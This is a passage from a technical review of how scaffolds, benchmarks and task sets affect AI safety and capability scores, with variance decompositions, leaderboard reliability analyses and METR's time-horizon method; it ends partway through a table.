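| Scaffold × benchmark | 1.5% |
| Model × scaffold | 0.5% |
| Scaffold | 0.5% |
| Residual | 77.6% |

Before rounding, the benchmark's share is about 33 times the scaffold's. The figures don't support the conclusion that evaluators should worry only about their choice of benchmark and use whichever scaffold is convenient.

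The benchmark's share of the variance depends heavily on what each benchmark counts as safe. With a direct call, models passed 90.8% of BBQ questions, 83.5% of TruthfulQA, 74.5% of XSTest and OR-Bench, and only 33.8% of the sycophancy questions, though the sycophancy benchmark may just be stricter. Benchmarks account for about 21% of the variance of direct-call responses, as calculated from these four rates, but only about 3% without sycophancy. Leaving sycophancy out would change the scaffold's share much less, so the ratio of the benchmark's share to the scaffold's would fall below 10.

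The ratio also compares variances, not points. If a source explains a share $s$ of the variance of single right-or-wrong responses, and the overall pass rate is $p$, then the standard deviation of its effects is

$$\sqrt{s\,p(1-p)}$$

About 74% of all responses were safe, which gives a standard deviation of about 17 points for benchmarks and 3 points for scaffolds. The ratio in points is therefore closer to six to one.

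Both shares look small because most of the variance of single responses is in the residual, which contains chance and all the differences between questions within a benchmark. A scaffold could therefore lower scores substantially and still account for little of the variance. If map-reduce had lowered scores by 20 points instead of 7, the scaffold's share would still have been only about 3%. The 15.1% also understates the effect of tasks, since it leaves out the difference between an easy BBQ question and a hard one.

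Map-reduce accounts for nearly all of the scaffold's 0.5%. With only the direct call, ReAct and the critic, the figure would have been about 0.01%. Adding another scaffold as damaging as map-reduce would have raised it above 0.5%. Three scaffolds built by one researcher can't show how much scaffolds in general affect safety scores.

The scaffold's interaction with the benchmark is about three times as large as its main effect. Gringras estimates that the three-way interaction between scaffold, model and benchmark, which the table leaves in the residual, accounts for another 0.8% of the variance. Together, the terms that involve the scaffold account for about 3.3% of the variance, and roughly five-sixths of that comes from interactions. Someone choosing between scaffolds can compare these terms with each other and ignore the benchmark's main effect, which is the same for every scaffold.

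The largest problem for ranking models is that their relative performance depends on the benchmark. This interaction between model and benchmark accounts for about 59% of the random variance in the analysis that produced the generalizability coefficient of 0.251 (95% interval 0 to 0.879). A model that avoids social bias may still be sycophantic, so its average over four benchmarks poorly predicts its score on a fifth. The coefficient also depends heavily on which data are included. It rises to 0.58 without the sycophancy benchmark, and it was zero before Gringras removed the invalid records.

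Claude Opus 4.6 helped build the evaluation software and was also one of the models tested. Leaving out Opus 4.6 reduces the map-reduce effect from −7.3 to −5.6 points.

### General-assistant tasks

Most questions in Gringras's experiment needed no tools. GAIA, the benchmark for general assistants, has questions that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning, so a scaffold has more to do. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three scaffolds on 139 GAIA questions, 53 from the easiest of three levels and 86 from the middle one. The scaffolds were ReAct; a planner-then-executor design; and a multi-agent design in which one role plans, another acts and a third reviews progress. Starace modelled the multi-agent design loosely on one by METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks that AI systems can complete.

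Five models attempted every question three times with each scaffold. Starace had published the hypotheses in advance, including the prediction that at least one model's scores would differ by ten points or more between scaffolds. They did. On the 86 harder questions, these were the gaps in points between each model's best and worst scaffold:

| Model | Provider errors counted as wrong | Provider errors left out |
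|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6 | 6 |

The 28-point gap is for Opus, which scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with the multi-agent scaffold. Judging by Starace's margins of error for pairs of scaffolds, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about five points between the best and worst of three equally good scaffolds on these questions. Chance could therefore explain GPT-5.5's gap, but it is unlikely to explain most of the others.

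The two columns differ because of a fault in the connection to Anthropic's models. A tool for fetching web pages sometimes returned an error code that the software couldn't read, and the attempt then failed. This mostly affected the multi-agent and planner-then-executor scaffolds. Counting the failures as wrong answers makes these scaffolds look worse than they were. But leaving the failures out may make them look better than they were, because questions that require fetching web pages may be harder than the rest. The true gap for Opus could well be between 14 and 28 points.

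The scaffolds also had different tools. ReAct had a web browser but no text editor, while the other two had a web search tool and a text editor. Comparisons with ReAct therefore reflect differences in tools as well as in how the work is organised. For Opus, the two scaffolds with identical tools gave almost the same results, and both did much better than ReAct on the harder questions. The tools could explain these results, but so could the plan that both scaffolds start with.

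Comparing the two scaffolds that have identical tools gives clearer evidence that the organisation of the work matters. On the harder questions, Gemini answered 86.0% correctly with planner-then-executor and 75.2% with the multi-agent scaffold. On the easier questions, Haiku answered only 22.6% correctly with planner-then-executor. That scaffold was therefore the best of the three for Gemini and clearly the worst for Haiku, though on different questions.

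Starace had also predicted that the most capable models would be less sensitive to the scaffold, because a strong model needs less help. Excluding provider errors, this held for the Claude models on the easier questions, where the gap was 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. Opus already answered 83% of these questions correctly with ReAct, which left the other scaffolds little room to improve. On the harder questions Opus had the largest gap, and Starace rejected the prediction. This doesn't show that stronger models are generally more sensitive, because GPT-5.5, also a leading model, had the smallest gap on those questions.

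Published scores seem to support the original prediction. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of scaffold design, lists reported coding scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet that range from 33.6% to 53.6% across scaffolds. For Claude Opus 4 and 4.5, the range is only 73.2% to 77.6%. But these scores come from different teams working under different conditions. The survey also lists fewer scaffolds for the newer models, which by itself narrows the range.

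All the models in Starace's experiment ran with their reasoning mode switched off to save money, which departed from the published plan. The results are therefore limited evidence about models that reason at length before they answer.

### Scientific and coding tasks

In two experiments on longer work, the scaffold mattered much less than the model. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) ran three models in two scaffolds more than 25,000 times. The tasks came from eight scientific domains and included simulating molecules, operating an atomic force microscope and identifying unknown ions in a solution. They used separate test questions to estimate each model's knowledge and reasoning ability in each domain, then used these estimates to predict its success on the tasks.

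Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the variance the equation explained, the domain and breadth of the task for 30.1%, and the scaffold for 1.5%. Gringras's shares are of the total variance, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable. Because the ability estimates differ from domain to domain, the 41.4% also includes some interaction between model and domain.

The small scaffold share is unsurprising because the two scaffolds were similar. ReAct put thoughts and tool calls in a single stream of text, while the other scaffold sent tool calls through a structured interface. The tools and the rest of the software were the same. The models varied more, ranging from GPT-4o (August 2024 version) to Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025).

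Ríos-García and colleagues also started some runs with the first steps of an earlier successful run, which they describe as an extreme form of scaffolding. On tasks with a fixed procedure, such as training a program to predict the properties of materials, one or two steps were enough to raise the success rate. On tasks that require forming and testing hypotheses, such as working out the structure of a molecule, only a nearly complete solution helped. Elicitation can therefore affect results on some of these tasks even if the choice between two similar scaffolds doesn't.

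*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, ICML 2026) tested two models in three open-source scaffolds on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro. For the same model, pass rates differed by 0 to 8 points between scaffolds. Only the largest gap, a difference of four tasks, was statistically distinguishable from zero. But the number of tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40.

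Each scaffold also failed in the same characteristic ways with both models. OpenCode tended to get stuck in idle loops until time ran out, while OpenHands often failed at checking its work or reached the turn limit. These failures would matter to a buyer even if the pass rates were identical, because they affect the bill and the waiting time. They can also affect the score, since an evaluation with a tight token budget would stop the more wasteful scaffold before it finished, which would lower its pass rate.

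*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports a similar pattern from a larger experiment, in which three models attempted 642 coding tasks in three scaffolds. Tasks accounted for 32% of the variance in whether a run succeeded, models for 2.7% and scaffolds for 0.3%. By the formula above, whatever the overall pass rate, the standard deviation of the scaffold effects is less than 3 points and that of the model effects is at most about 8 points. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one scaffold and 2.6 million in another, while GLM-5.3 used about the same number in all three scaffolds. In 13 runs, the grader crashed because a scaffold had led the model to build part of a program with a different version of the Node software from the one the grader used.

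Scaffolds look more important in *MedicalHarness* (2026), which tested five models on medical tasks in four environments. The model accounted for 58% of the variance, the scaffold for 12%, their interaction for another 12% and repeated runs for the remaining 18%. The main reason for the higher figures is that this calculation has no separate share for tasks, which takes up much of the total elsewhere:

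| Study | Variance of | Tasks | Models | Scaffolds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Safety Under Scaffolding* | single responses | 15.1% (benchmarks only) | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| *SWE-Bench Pro V2* | single runs | 32% | 2.7% | 0.3% |
| *MedicalHarness* | outcomes, without a task share | – | 58% | 12% |

The scaffold's share varies by a factor of 40 between these studies, but its ratio to the model's share varies much less, from about a third to a ninth. The ratio still depends on which models are included. On one of the medical environments, the scaffold's variance was 0.64 times the model's with all five models and 1.45 times with only three of them. *How good is your harness?* reports that on Terminal-Bench 2.0, choosing the best scaffold improves results about as much as choosing the best model.

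### Small averages and large single effects

A scaffold can have almost no average effect on sycophancy scores and still change individual models' scores a lot. Under map-reduce, the five models' scores changed by −16.8, −4.2, +1.2, +3.3 and +18.8 points. The average change is about half a point, but the standard deviation is more than 11 points. A regulator who wants to know whether map-reduce makes models in general more sycophantic could use the average, but a company that plans to run Opus in this scaffold needs the result for Opus, which was a change of −16.8 points.

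A large effect in one combination of model, benchmark and scaffold also adds little to the share of total variance that scaffolds explain. Map-reduce lowered DeepSeek's score on TruthfulQA by 37.8 points, but this combination produced only 817 of the 60,112 responses. If this drop had been the only scaffold effect in the experiment, it would have accounted for about 1% of the variance.

Opposite changes can also cancel out within a single score. On 500 factual questions about AI, the models' average score under map-reduce was within a point of the direct-call score, but 30.9% of individual answers switched between right and wrong. Hardy and colleagues also found on agent leaderboards that changing the scaffold can alter which tasks a system solves without improving its overall score. Some of these switches are due to chance.

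When a study makes many comparisons, some will show large effects by chance. Gringras compared the three scaffolds with a direct call in 23 combinations of model and benchmark, for a total of 69 comparisons. With about 500 sycophancy questions per configuration, the standard error of a change is about three points. If the scaffolds had no effect, the most extreme of 69 such changes might reach about eight points, so the changes for Opus and Llama are far too large to be luck. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports a 27-point gap between two scaffolds for GPT-4o, but this could be luck, because it comes from one attempt at each of 15 tasks and amounts to a difference of four tasks.

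## Analyses of public leaderboards

On most public leaderboards, teams submit the systems they have built, and nobody decides which models run in which scaffolds, as a researcher would in an experiment. A leaderboard can therefore cover far more scaffolds than one researcher could feasibly test, but most combinations of model and scaffold are missing. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* tested all twelve combinations of three models and four scaffolds. On the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, the entries that clearly name their model cover 30 models and 34 scaffolds but only 55 of the 1,020 possible combinations.

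The gaps do more harm than random ones would, because teams choose a model and a scaffold together and tune one to suit the other. A high score can come from a good scaffold, a good match between scaffold and model, months of engineering, or early access to a new model, and the leaderboard doesn't separate these effects.

### How shared models link the scores

Suppose a leaderboard contains four scores:

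| | Scaffold P | Scaffold Q |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | – |
| Model B | 50 | 65 |
| Model C | – | 60 |

Models A and C never ran in the same scaffold, so the 20-point gap between them could come from the models or the scaffolds. Model B ran in both scaffolds, beating A by 10 points in P and C by 5 points in Q, which suggests that C is about 5 points better than A. Without B's score in Q, there would be no way to compare A and C, because one could credit any number of points to model C and subtract them from scaffold Q without changing C's predicted score of 60.

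The link is valid only if neither scaffold gives B a special advantage. If Q's developers tuned it for B, and the tuning accounts for ten of B's 65 points, then C is really 15 points better than A. Readers can't detect this from the four scores, because an equation with only main effects has four free parameters here and fits the scores perfectly.

Hardy and colleagues explain in *Agent Evaluation Reliability* that an analysis of several benchmarks needs overlap in the models and scaffolds tested on them. Some models must appear on more than one benchmark, or the analysis can't separate a model's general ability from its ability on one benchmark. The same applies to scaffolds. The same pair of model and scaffold must also appear on several benchmarks to show whether the model suits the scaffold in general or only on one benchmark. Without this overlap, a Bayesian analysis still produces estimates,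 but they depend largely on the prior.

### One model in many scaffolds

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Have Converged*, analysed the SWE-bench leaderboards as they stood on 30 July 2026. For each submission, the maintainers publish which problems it solved. But 54% of the 134 submissions to SWE-bench Verified don't name a single usable model, so the researchers couldn't use them to compare models and scaffolds. For the rest, they calculated the range between the best and worst scores when one thing changes and the other stays the same:

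| What stays the same | What changes | Median range in points |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Scaffold | 15.6 |
| Scaffold | Model | 12.0 |
| Model and scaffold | Date of submission | 5.4 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the widest range, solving between 33.6% and 63.4% of the problems across nine scaffolds. By comparison, the thirty best submissions on the leaderboard are all within 8.8 points of each other.

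The medians don't show that scaffolds matter more than models. Submissions date from 2023 to 2025, and both the scaffolds and the teams' experience with them improved over that time. The comparisons also contain different numbers of scores. Even if scores varied equally in both cases, the range across nine scaffolds would typically be more than twice as wide as the range across two repeat submissions. The 5.4-point figure comes from only five pairs of model and scaffold, and it isn't a pure measure of chance, because a team can change its scaffold between submissions. Three submissions of the scaffold EPAM AI/Run with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 198, 277 and 314 of the 500 problems.

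Liu and colleagues also took 20 combinations that share enough models and scaffolds, and fitted an equation that predicts each score by adding a scaffold effect and a model effect. The fitted effects spanned 37.6 points for scaffolds and 47.9 for models, and the equation explained 98.9% of the variance ($R^2 = 0.989$). However, with ten scaffolds and seven models, the equation has 16 free parameters, so it would explain about 79% of the variance even if the scores were random. Correcting for this lowers the figure to about 95%. That is still high, but with only four more scores than parameters, the fit cannot rule out substantial interactions between scaffolds and models.

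More direct tests did find interactions. The researchers took pairs of scaffolds that had both run with the same two models and checked whether the gap between the scaffolds was the same for both models. EPAM AI/Run solved 95 more problems than SWE-agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only 51 more with Claude Sonnet 4. EPAM AI/Run and another scaffold, Agentless, switched order between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, and the gap changed by 15.1 points. Six of nine such interactions were statistically significant after correction for multiple testing.

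These tests account for chance in which problems the benchmark contains, but not for differences between repeat submissions. All the examples above involve EPAM AI/Run with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose three submissions differed by up to 116 problems. The researchers averaged the three. When they instead used only the best submission for each combination, five of the nine interactions remained significant, so the interactions don't depend entirely on the averaging. Their sizes are still uncertain.

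### Who submitted the model

The influence of the team also appears on a leaderboard of models rather than systems. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, analysed more than 4,000 models on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which covers six benchmarks of instruction following, mathematics, knowledge and reasoning. They split the variance of the benchmark scores among four pieces of information about each score. These are the benchmark, the model's architecture, its contributor (who submitted it) and its deployment type, such as a chat model or a merger of several models:

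| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | 43.1% |
| Contributor | 8.6% |
| Architecture | 4.2% |
| Deployment type | 1.9% |
| Interactions between them | 27.3% |
| Residual | 15.0% |

If every model takes all six benchmarks, the benchmark's main effect doesn't change the ranking. With that effect excluded, the contributor accounts for about 15% of the remaining variance, roughly twice as much as the architecture. The contributor category also reflects training data, computing power, tuning and how well the submitter documented the model, so this result doesn't mean that the same model would score better if someone else submitted it. Those factors are real differences between models, but someone who wants to know which architecture is best would have to treat them as error.

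The analysis has no separate term for the prompt or scaffold, so these shares can't be compared with those from experiments on elicitation. One result resembles an interaction between method and task. After accounting for general ability, entries marked as using a chat template, the special formatting that chat models expect, scored much higher on instruction following and lower on a test of reasoning about stories. But these entries also tend to be models with instruction training, so the leaderboard data aren't enough to determine how much of the difference comes from the formatting.

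The 4,000 models also provide less information than 4,000 independent models would, because many are modified versions of a few base models. *AI Cartography* allows for this by grouping models by contributor when it estimates a single general ability for each model. The resulting ranking is similar to the published one overall, with a rank correlation of 0.86, but only one of the models in the published top 1% remains in the top 1%. The researchers conclude that top positions are very sensitive to noise. But noise may not explain all of the change, because a model that is unusually strong in mathematics, for example, would lose places in a ranking of general ability.

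### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), from a research group at Princeton University, has fewer scaffolds than SWE-bench but better links between them. The group runs the evaluations itself, which removes some of the differences between submitters. According to *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), the group built one general-purpose scaffold, set up the same way across benchmarks, and took specialised scaffolds from earlier work.

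Hardy and colleagues analysed 29,923 right-or-wrong results from HAL, covering 54 models, 13 scaffolds and 1,117 tasks. The tasks come from nine benchmarks in areas including web browsing, customer service and scientific programming. The same model at two levels of reasoning effort counts as two models. Nine models ran on every benchmark. The general-purpose scaffold ran on eight benchmarks, and a second scaffold ran on the ninth and at least one of the others. The other eleven scaffolds each ran on only one benchmark, so the comparison of scaffolds across benchmarks depends on the first two.

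For each benchmark, the researchers fitted a Bayesian logistic mixed model with effects for task, model and scaffold and the three two-way interactions. They then calculated separate generalizability coefficients for ranking systems and for ranking models. The last column is the coefficient for models if the benchmark had unlimited tasks of the same kind:

| Benchmark | Scaffolds | Combinations run | Systems | Models | Models, unlimited tasks |
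|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | 2 | 30 of 36 | 0.935 | 0.182 | 0.210 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | 3 | 56 of 102 | 0.972 | 0.841 | 0.892 |
| GAIA | 2 | 34 of 42 | 0.990 | 0.318 | 0.325 |
| Online-Mind2Web | 2 | 23 of 26 | 0.974 | 0.148 | 0.153 |
| SciCode | 3 | 37 of 51 | 0.975 | 0.811 | 0.840 |
| ScienceAgentBench | 2 | 25 of 38 | 0.987 | 0.628 | 0.683 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 2 | 26 of 48 | 0.993 | 0.543 | 0.552 |
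| τ-bench Airline | 3 | 42 of 69 | 0.944 | 0.572 | 0.669 |
| USACO | 2 | 14 of 26 | 0.994 | 0.375 | 0.377 |

All nine benchmarks rank systems very reliably, but many rank models poorly. On GAIA, the coefficient is 0.990 for systems and 0.318 for models. An unlimited number of tasks would raise the coefficient for models by about 0.10 on τ-bench Airline, the largest gain, and by less than 0.01 on GAIA.

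A leaderboard can have a high coefficient overall and still rank its top submissions unreliably. For SWE-bench Verified, Liu and colleagues calculated a similar coefficient, which measures how consistently the problems rank the submissions. It was 0.994 for all 134 submissions but 0.475 for the top ten. The top ten all solved the same 285 problems and failed the same 51, so only the other 164 could separate them. Among the top thirty, no submission differed significantly from the one ranked just below it.

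### Do scaffolds agree on which model is best?

Hardy and colleagues also estimated how well two randomly chosen scaffolds would agree on the ranking of the same models on the same tasks. The estimates, which can be read as correlations, ranged from 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard. The 95% interval for Online-Mind2Web is 0.004 to 0.577, so the rankings from two scaffolds could be almost unrelated or agree fairly well.

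By the formulas, if each model runs in only one scaffold, agreement between two scaffolds on a long benchmark should be nearly the same as the coefficient for models with unlimited tasks. On Online-Mind2Web they are 0.151 and 0.153, so the coefficients for models in the table seem to describe rankings from a single scaffold. If so, averaging over five scaffolds would raise the upper limit on GAIA from 0.33 to about 0.71.

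The bigger problem is that two or three scaffolds per benchmark are too few to estimate how much scaffolds vary. Some benchmarks have even less information about how well particular models fit particular scaffolds. Only two of the 24 models on SWE-bench Verified Mini ran in both scaffolds, and only one of the 13 on USACO did. If no model had run in both, the analysis could not have distinguished a good model from a good match between model and scaffold. Because both components have the same prior, the estimated upper limit for a single scaffold would have been 0.5, whatever the true value. The actual estimates, 0.552 for SWE-bench Verified Mini and 0.377 for USACO, are not far from 0.5, so they are weak evidence about how reliably these benchmarks rank models.

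*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* excluded a "few-shot" scaffold, which gives the model worked examples, because leaked data had invalidated the scaffold's results. Hardy and colleagues include that scaffold among the three in their τ-bench Airline data, so part of the variation they attribute to scaffolds there may come from the leak.

### Spreading tasks over several benchmarks

Some people use a leaderboard to find out which model is best across many kinds of work. For that purpose, a model's special strength on one benchmark is another source of error. Let $b$ be the number of benchmarks, $k$ the number of scaffolds and $N$ the total number of tasks. If each model attempts every task in every scaffold, the error variance is

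$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{model×scaffold}}}{k} + \frac{1}{b}\left(\sigma^2_{\text{model×benchmark}} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{three-way}}}{k}\right) + \frac{1}{N}\left(\sigma^2_{\text{model×task}} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{residual}}}{k}\right)$$

The three-way term covers cases where a model suits a scaffold only on a particular benchmark. Adding tasks from the same benchmark reduces only the last part of the error. Spreading the same number of tasks over more benchmarks also reduces the middle part.

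To estimate these components, Hardy and colleagues fitted one equation to all nine benchmarks. On the log-odds scale, their estimates correspond to variances of about 0.61 for models, 0.27 for model by benchmark, 0.13 for model by scaffold, 0.30 for the three-way interaction and 0.77 for model by task. The residual is 3.29. Putting these numbers into the formula gives:

| Design | Runs per model | Error variance | Coefficient |
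|---|---|---|---|
| 200 tasks from one benchmark, one scaffold | 200 | 0.72 | 0.46 |
| 200 tasks from nine benchmarks, one scaffold | 200 | 0.21 | 0.74 |
| 100 tasks from nine benchmarks, two scaffolds | 200 | 0.14 | 0.82 |

The first two rows are close to the researchers' result, a rise from about 0.44 to 0.75 for the same number of tasks. Under the same normality assumption as before, this rise increases the share of model pairs in the right order from about 73% to 83%. The last row suggests that using a second scaffold would then help more than keeping all 200 tasks.

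The estimate for a second scaffold is very uncertain, though. The standard deviation of the interaction between model and scaffold could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.61. Raising it across that range, with everything else fixed, lowers the coefficient for nine benchmarks and one scaffold from about 0.88 to 0.57.

The benefit of pooling also depends on the quality of the benchmarks. CORE-Bench Hard separates the models best, mainly when they run in its own specialised scaffold. When the researchers repeated the analysis without this benchmark, the projected coefficient no longer reached two-thirds. Adding several noisy benchmarks might therefore help less than adding a single good one. A company that only wants a coding assistant also has no reason to average away strength on coding benchmarks, because that strength is what it is trying to measure.

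### What a cheaper leaderboard would cost

Running all of HAL cost more than $47,000. Hardy and colleagues project that running an equal number of tasks from each benchmark would give comparable reliability for about $19,000. Running about 14 tasks per benchmark would cost $8,144, 83% less than the full set, and give a coefficient of about 0.71.

That target is somewhat arbitrary, because the researchers borrowed it from rules about the smallest signal that laboratory instruments can detect. Lowering the coefficient from 0.75 to 0.71 reduces the share of pairs ranked correctly by only about one percentage point. An evaluator could use the savings to test more scaffolds.

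The researchers also drew small sets of tasks at random from the existing data and compared the resulting rankings with the full one. With 15 tasks per benchmark, the average rank correlation was 0.93, and the same model came first in 83% of the draws. With five tasks, it came first in 64%. This result supports the claim that many tasks are redundant, but it can't show whether the ranking would hold with other scaffolds, because all the rankings compared use the same scaffolds.

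### Checks on other data

If the pooled analysis separates a model's general ability from the conditions it happened to run in, it should predict results elsewhere better than a plain average of HAL scores. Hardy and colleagues tested this on four outside benchmarks. When HAL included a version of the outside benchmark, they removed it before making the prediction. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order:

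| Outside benchmark | Models compared | Plain HAL average | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard | 7 | 0.43 | 0.71 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7 | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 20 | 0.57 | 0.77 |
| τ²-bench | 6 | 0.33 | 0.87 |

On average, the pooled estimate put about 89% of pairs in the same order as the outside benchmark, compared with 73% for the plain average. The improvement may come largely from how the two methods handle missing combinations. A plain average is inflated for a model that ran on easy benchmarks or in good scaffolds, and the pooled equation is meant to correct for this.

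The pooled estimate did better on all four benchmarks, but three of them share only six or seven models with HAL, and all four 95% intervals for the improvement include zero. The pooled estimate also did better in a combined analysis of 52 observations (0.63 versus 0.43). The evidence suggests that the adjustment helps, but does not establish by how much.

The researchers repeated the pooling analysis on the Harbor Index, a collection of 82 difficult tasks from 29 benchmarks. The data cover 18 of the 36 possible combinations of nine models and four scaffolds. Spreading tasks over more benchmarks again improved the projected reliability, but the researchers used only the 13 benchmarks with at least three tasks, because many contribute only one or two. When they required four or five tasks per benchmark, the reliability fell. They suspect this is partly because the index's creators chose tasks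 for difficulty and quality rather than at random. The results therefore support the general advice to use several benchmarks, but they can't confirm the rise from 0.44 to 0.75.

### When estimation methods disagree

With so few scaffolds, the statistical method can also change the result. Hardy and colleagues estimated the components in five ways. Four were linear and logistic equations, each fitted by likelihood and by Bayesian methods. The fifth, called DISCO, measures how far apart the scores in different groups are and makes no assumption about the shape of their distribution. The table shows three of the estimated shares of variance:

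| Method | Scaffold, on GAIA | Task, on SciCode | Task × model, on SciCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, likelihood | 4% | 24% | 13% |
| Linear, Bayesian | 47% | 23% | 12% |
| Logistic, likelihood | 3% | 77% | 1% |
| Logistic, Bayesian | 19% | 72% | 4% |
| DISCO | 2% | 21% | 51% |

Estimates of the scaffold's share on GAIA vary because the data contain only two scaffolds, so the estimates depend heavily on the prior. The prior puts half its weight on standard deviations above about 1.9. An effect of this size would be large but possible on the log-odds scale, but it is impossible on the linear scale, where scores run from 0 to 1. This may explain the 47%. The Bayesian figures are also averages over posterior distributions with long upper tails, so a small probability of very large values raises them.

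The share of variation attributed to the task on SciCode depends mostly on the scale. Every model scored below 10% on SciCode, and a linear equation treats most of the variation in such low scores as chance. The DISCO figure for the interaction between task and model is high because DISCO has no residual term, so it includes chance variation in the interactions.

Hardy and colleagues recommend drawing conclusions when the methods agree on the order of the main sources, and collecting more data when they don't. This is reasonable, but methods that use different scales can give different shares even with perfect data. The two logistic estimates of the effect of scaffolds on GAIA, 3% and 19%, use the same scale, so their disagreement is a better sign that there is too little data.

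### Stable rankings across 33 scaffolds

*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) seems to reach a more optimistic conclusion about rankings. The study uses seven of the HAL benchmarks and Terminal-Bench 2.0, with 33 scaffolds in total, and finds that the order of systems remains stable when the scaffold changes. This would conflict with Hardy and colleagues' low coefficients for models if it meant that models keep their order across scaffolds.

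Ndzomga tested whether a few tasks are enough to reproduce the ranking from a full benchmark. In one test, he set aside all the systems that used a particular scaffold and chose tasks using only the results of the others. He then ranked the systems he had set aside, once by their scores on the chosen tasks and once by their scores on the full benchmark. With the best selection method for each benchmark, the two rankings had an average rank correlation of 0.92. Predictions of the actual scores were much worse, with an $R^2$ of 0.65.

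Each system kept the same scaffold in the ranking on the chosen tasks and the ranking on the full benchmark. If a model does well only because it suits its scaffold, it does well in both, and this counts as agreement. The rankings therefore compare systems, and their agreement is consistent with Hardy and colleagues' coefficients of 0.935 to 0.994 for systems. This agreement doesn't show whether the models would keep their order with a different scaffold.

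The chosen tasks are also part of the full benchmark, which raises the correlation. Even if every score were pure chance, a ranking from half of the tasks would have a correlation of about 0.7 with the full ranking, so the reported correlations should be compared with 0.7 rather than zero. They are clearly higher than 0.7. The HAL results call for some caution because each HAL benchmark had only two scaffolds, while Terminal-Bench had 23. Setting one HAL scaffold aside meant choosing tasks from the results of just the other one.

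To save money when ranking new systems, Ndzomga recommends using only tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier attempts passed. This removed 44% to 70% of the tasks on the seven benchmarks with enough tasks of medium difficulty. Six of these are HAL benchmarks, and across those six the rule would save about $447 per system. When he applied it to systems with a new scaffold, the average rank correlation was 0.93. The rule doesn't work on SciCode, where only four of the 65 tasks are in the right range, and choosing the tasks requires full results from at least five to ten systems.

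Ndzomga also argues that rankings are less vulnerable to bias than scores, because stretching or shifting the whole scale leaves the order unchanged. But interactions can still change the order, as in the reversals that Liu and colleagues found on SWE-bench.

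## METR's time horizon under different tasks, scaffolds and scoring rules

The research organisation METR reports an absolute level of ability, whereas people mostly use leaderboards to rank models and systems. Its researchers noticed that models often fail because they can't string many steps together, even when they have the skill for each one. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) therefore proposed the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes humans, that a model completes with a given probability, usually 50%.

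Since 2025 METR has varied its tasks, scaffolds, statistical equation and scoring, and has published enough figures to compare the effects.

### From human working times to a horizon

According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation first hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks. They have about five years of relevant experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the models. A task's recorded length is the geometric mean of the times of their successful attempts, so if two people take one hour and four hours, the length is two hours. For tasks without such times, METR mostly relies on estimates by researchers or experts.

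The tasks come from three collections. SWAA contains very short software tasks, HCAST contains longer ones in software, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, and RE-Bench contains research problems in machine learning. Each model usually gets six to eight runs per task, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta\,(\log h - \log t)$$

Here $p$ is the model's chance of completing a task of human length $t$, $h$ is its 50% horizon, and $\beta$ sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If $h$ is two hours and $\beta$ is 1, the model completes 50% of two-hour tasks, 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

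The curve gives an average success rate over tasks of the same length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on the first task set. METR reports that, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always passed about a third, always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it passed about half of these runs overall, at least two-thirds of the variance between single runs came from differences between tasks. Choosing other tasks of the same length could therefore change the horizon more than adding runs on the same tasks would.

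METR calculates its margins of error with a bootstrap, which simulates repeating the evaluation by resampling the data. The roughly 230 tasks in the current set belong to about 80 families of similar tasks. METR draws families at random with replacement, so some can appear more than once and others not at all. It then draws tasks within each family and runs within each task in the same way, and fits the curve again. After many repetitions, the margin of error is the range that contains the middle 95% of the resulting horizons.

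This procedure treats tasks as random and the scaffold as fixed, so an unsuitable scaffold would lower the horizon without widening the interval. The interval also leaves out uncertainty about the shape of the curve and about human completion times. In a March note on modelling choices, METR (2026) estimated that 80% of individual human completion times fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four.

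Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that METR timed a very small and biased sample of people. If these people were too slow by the same factor on every task, every horizon would be too long by that factor, but the growth rate would not change. An error confined to long tasks would distort the growth rate, because only the newest models are good enough for their horizons to depend on those tasks.

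### The same models on a new task set

In January 2026, METR (2026) replaced its original 170 tasks with a set of 228, called Time Horizon 1.1. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, often because a description was confusing or the scoring had errors. METR gives estimates from both sets for seven models, in minutes:

| Model | Original tasks | Time Horizon 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
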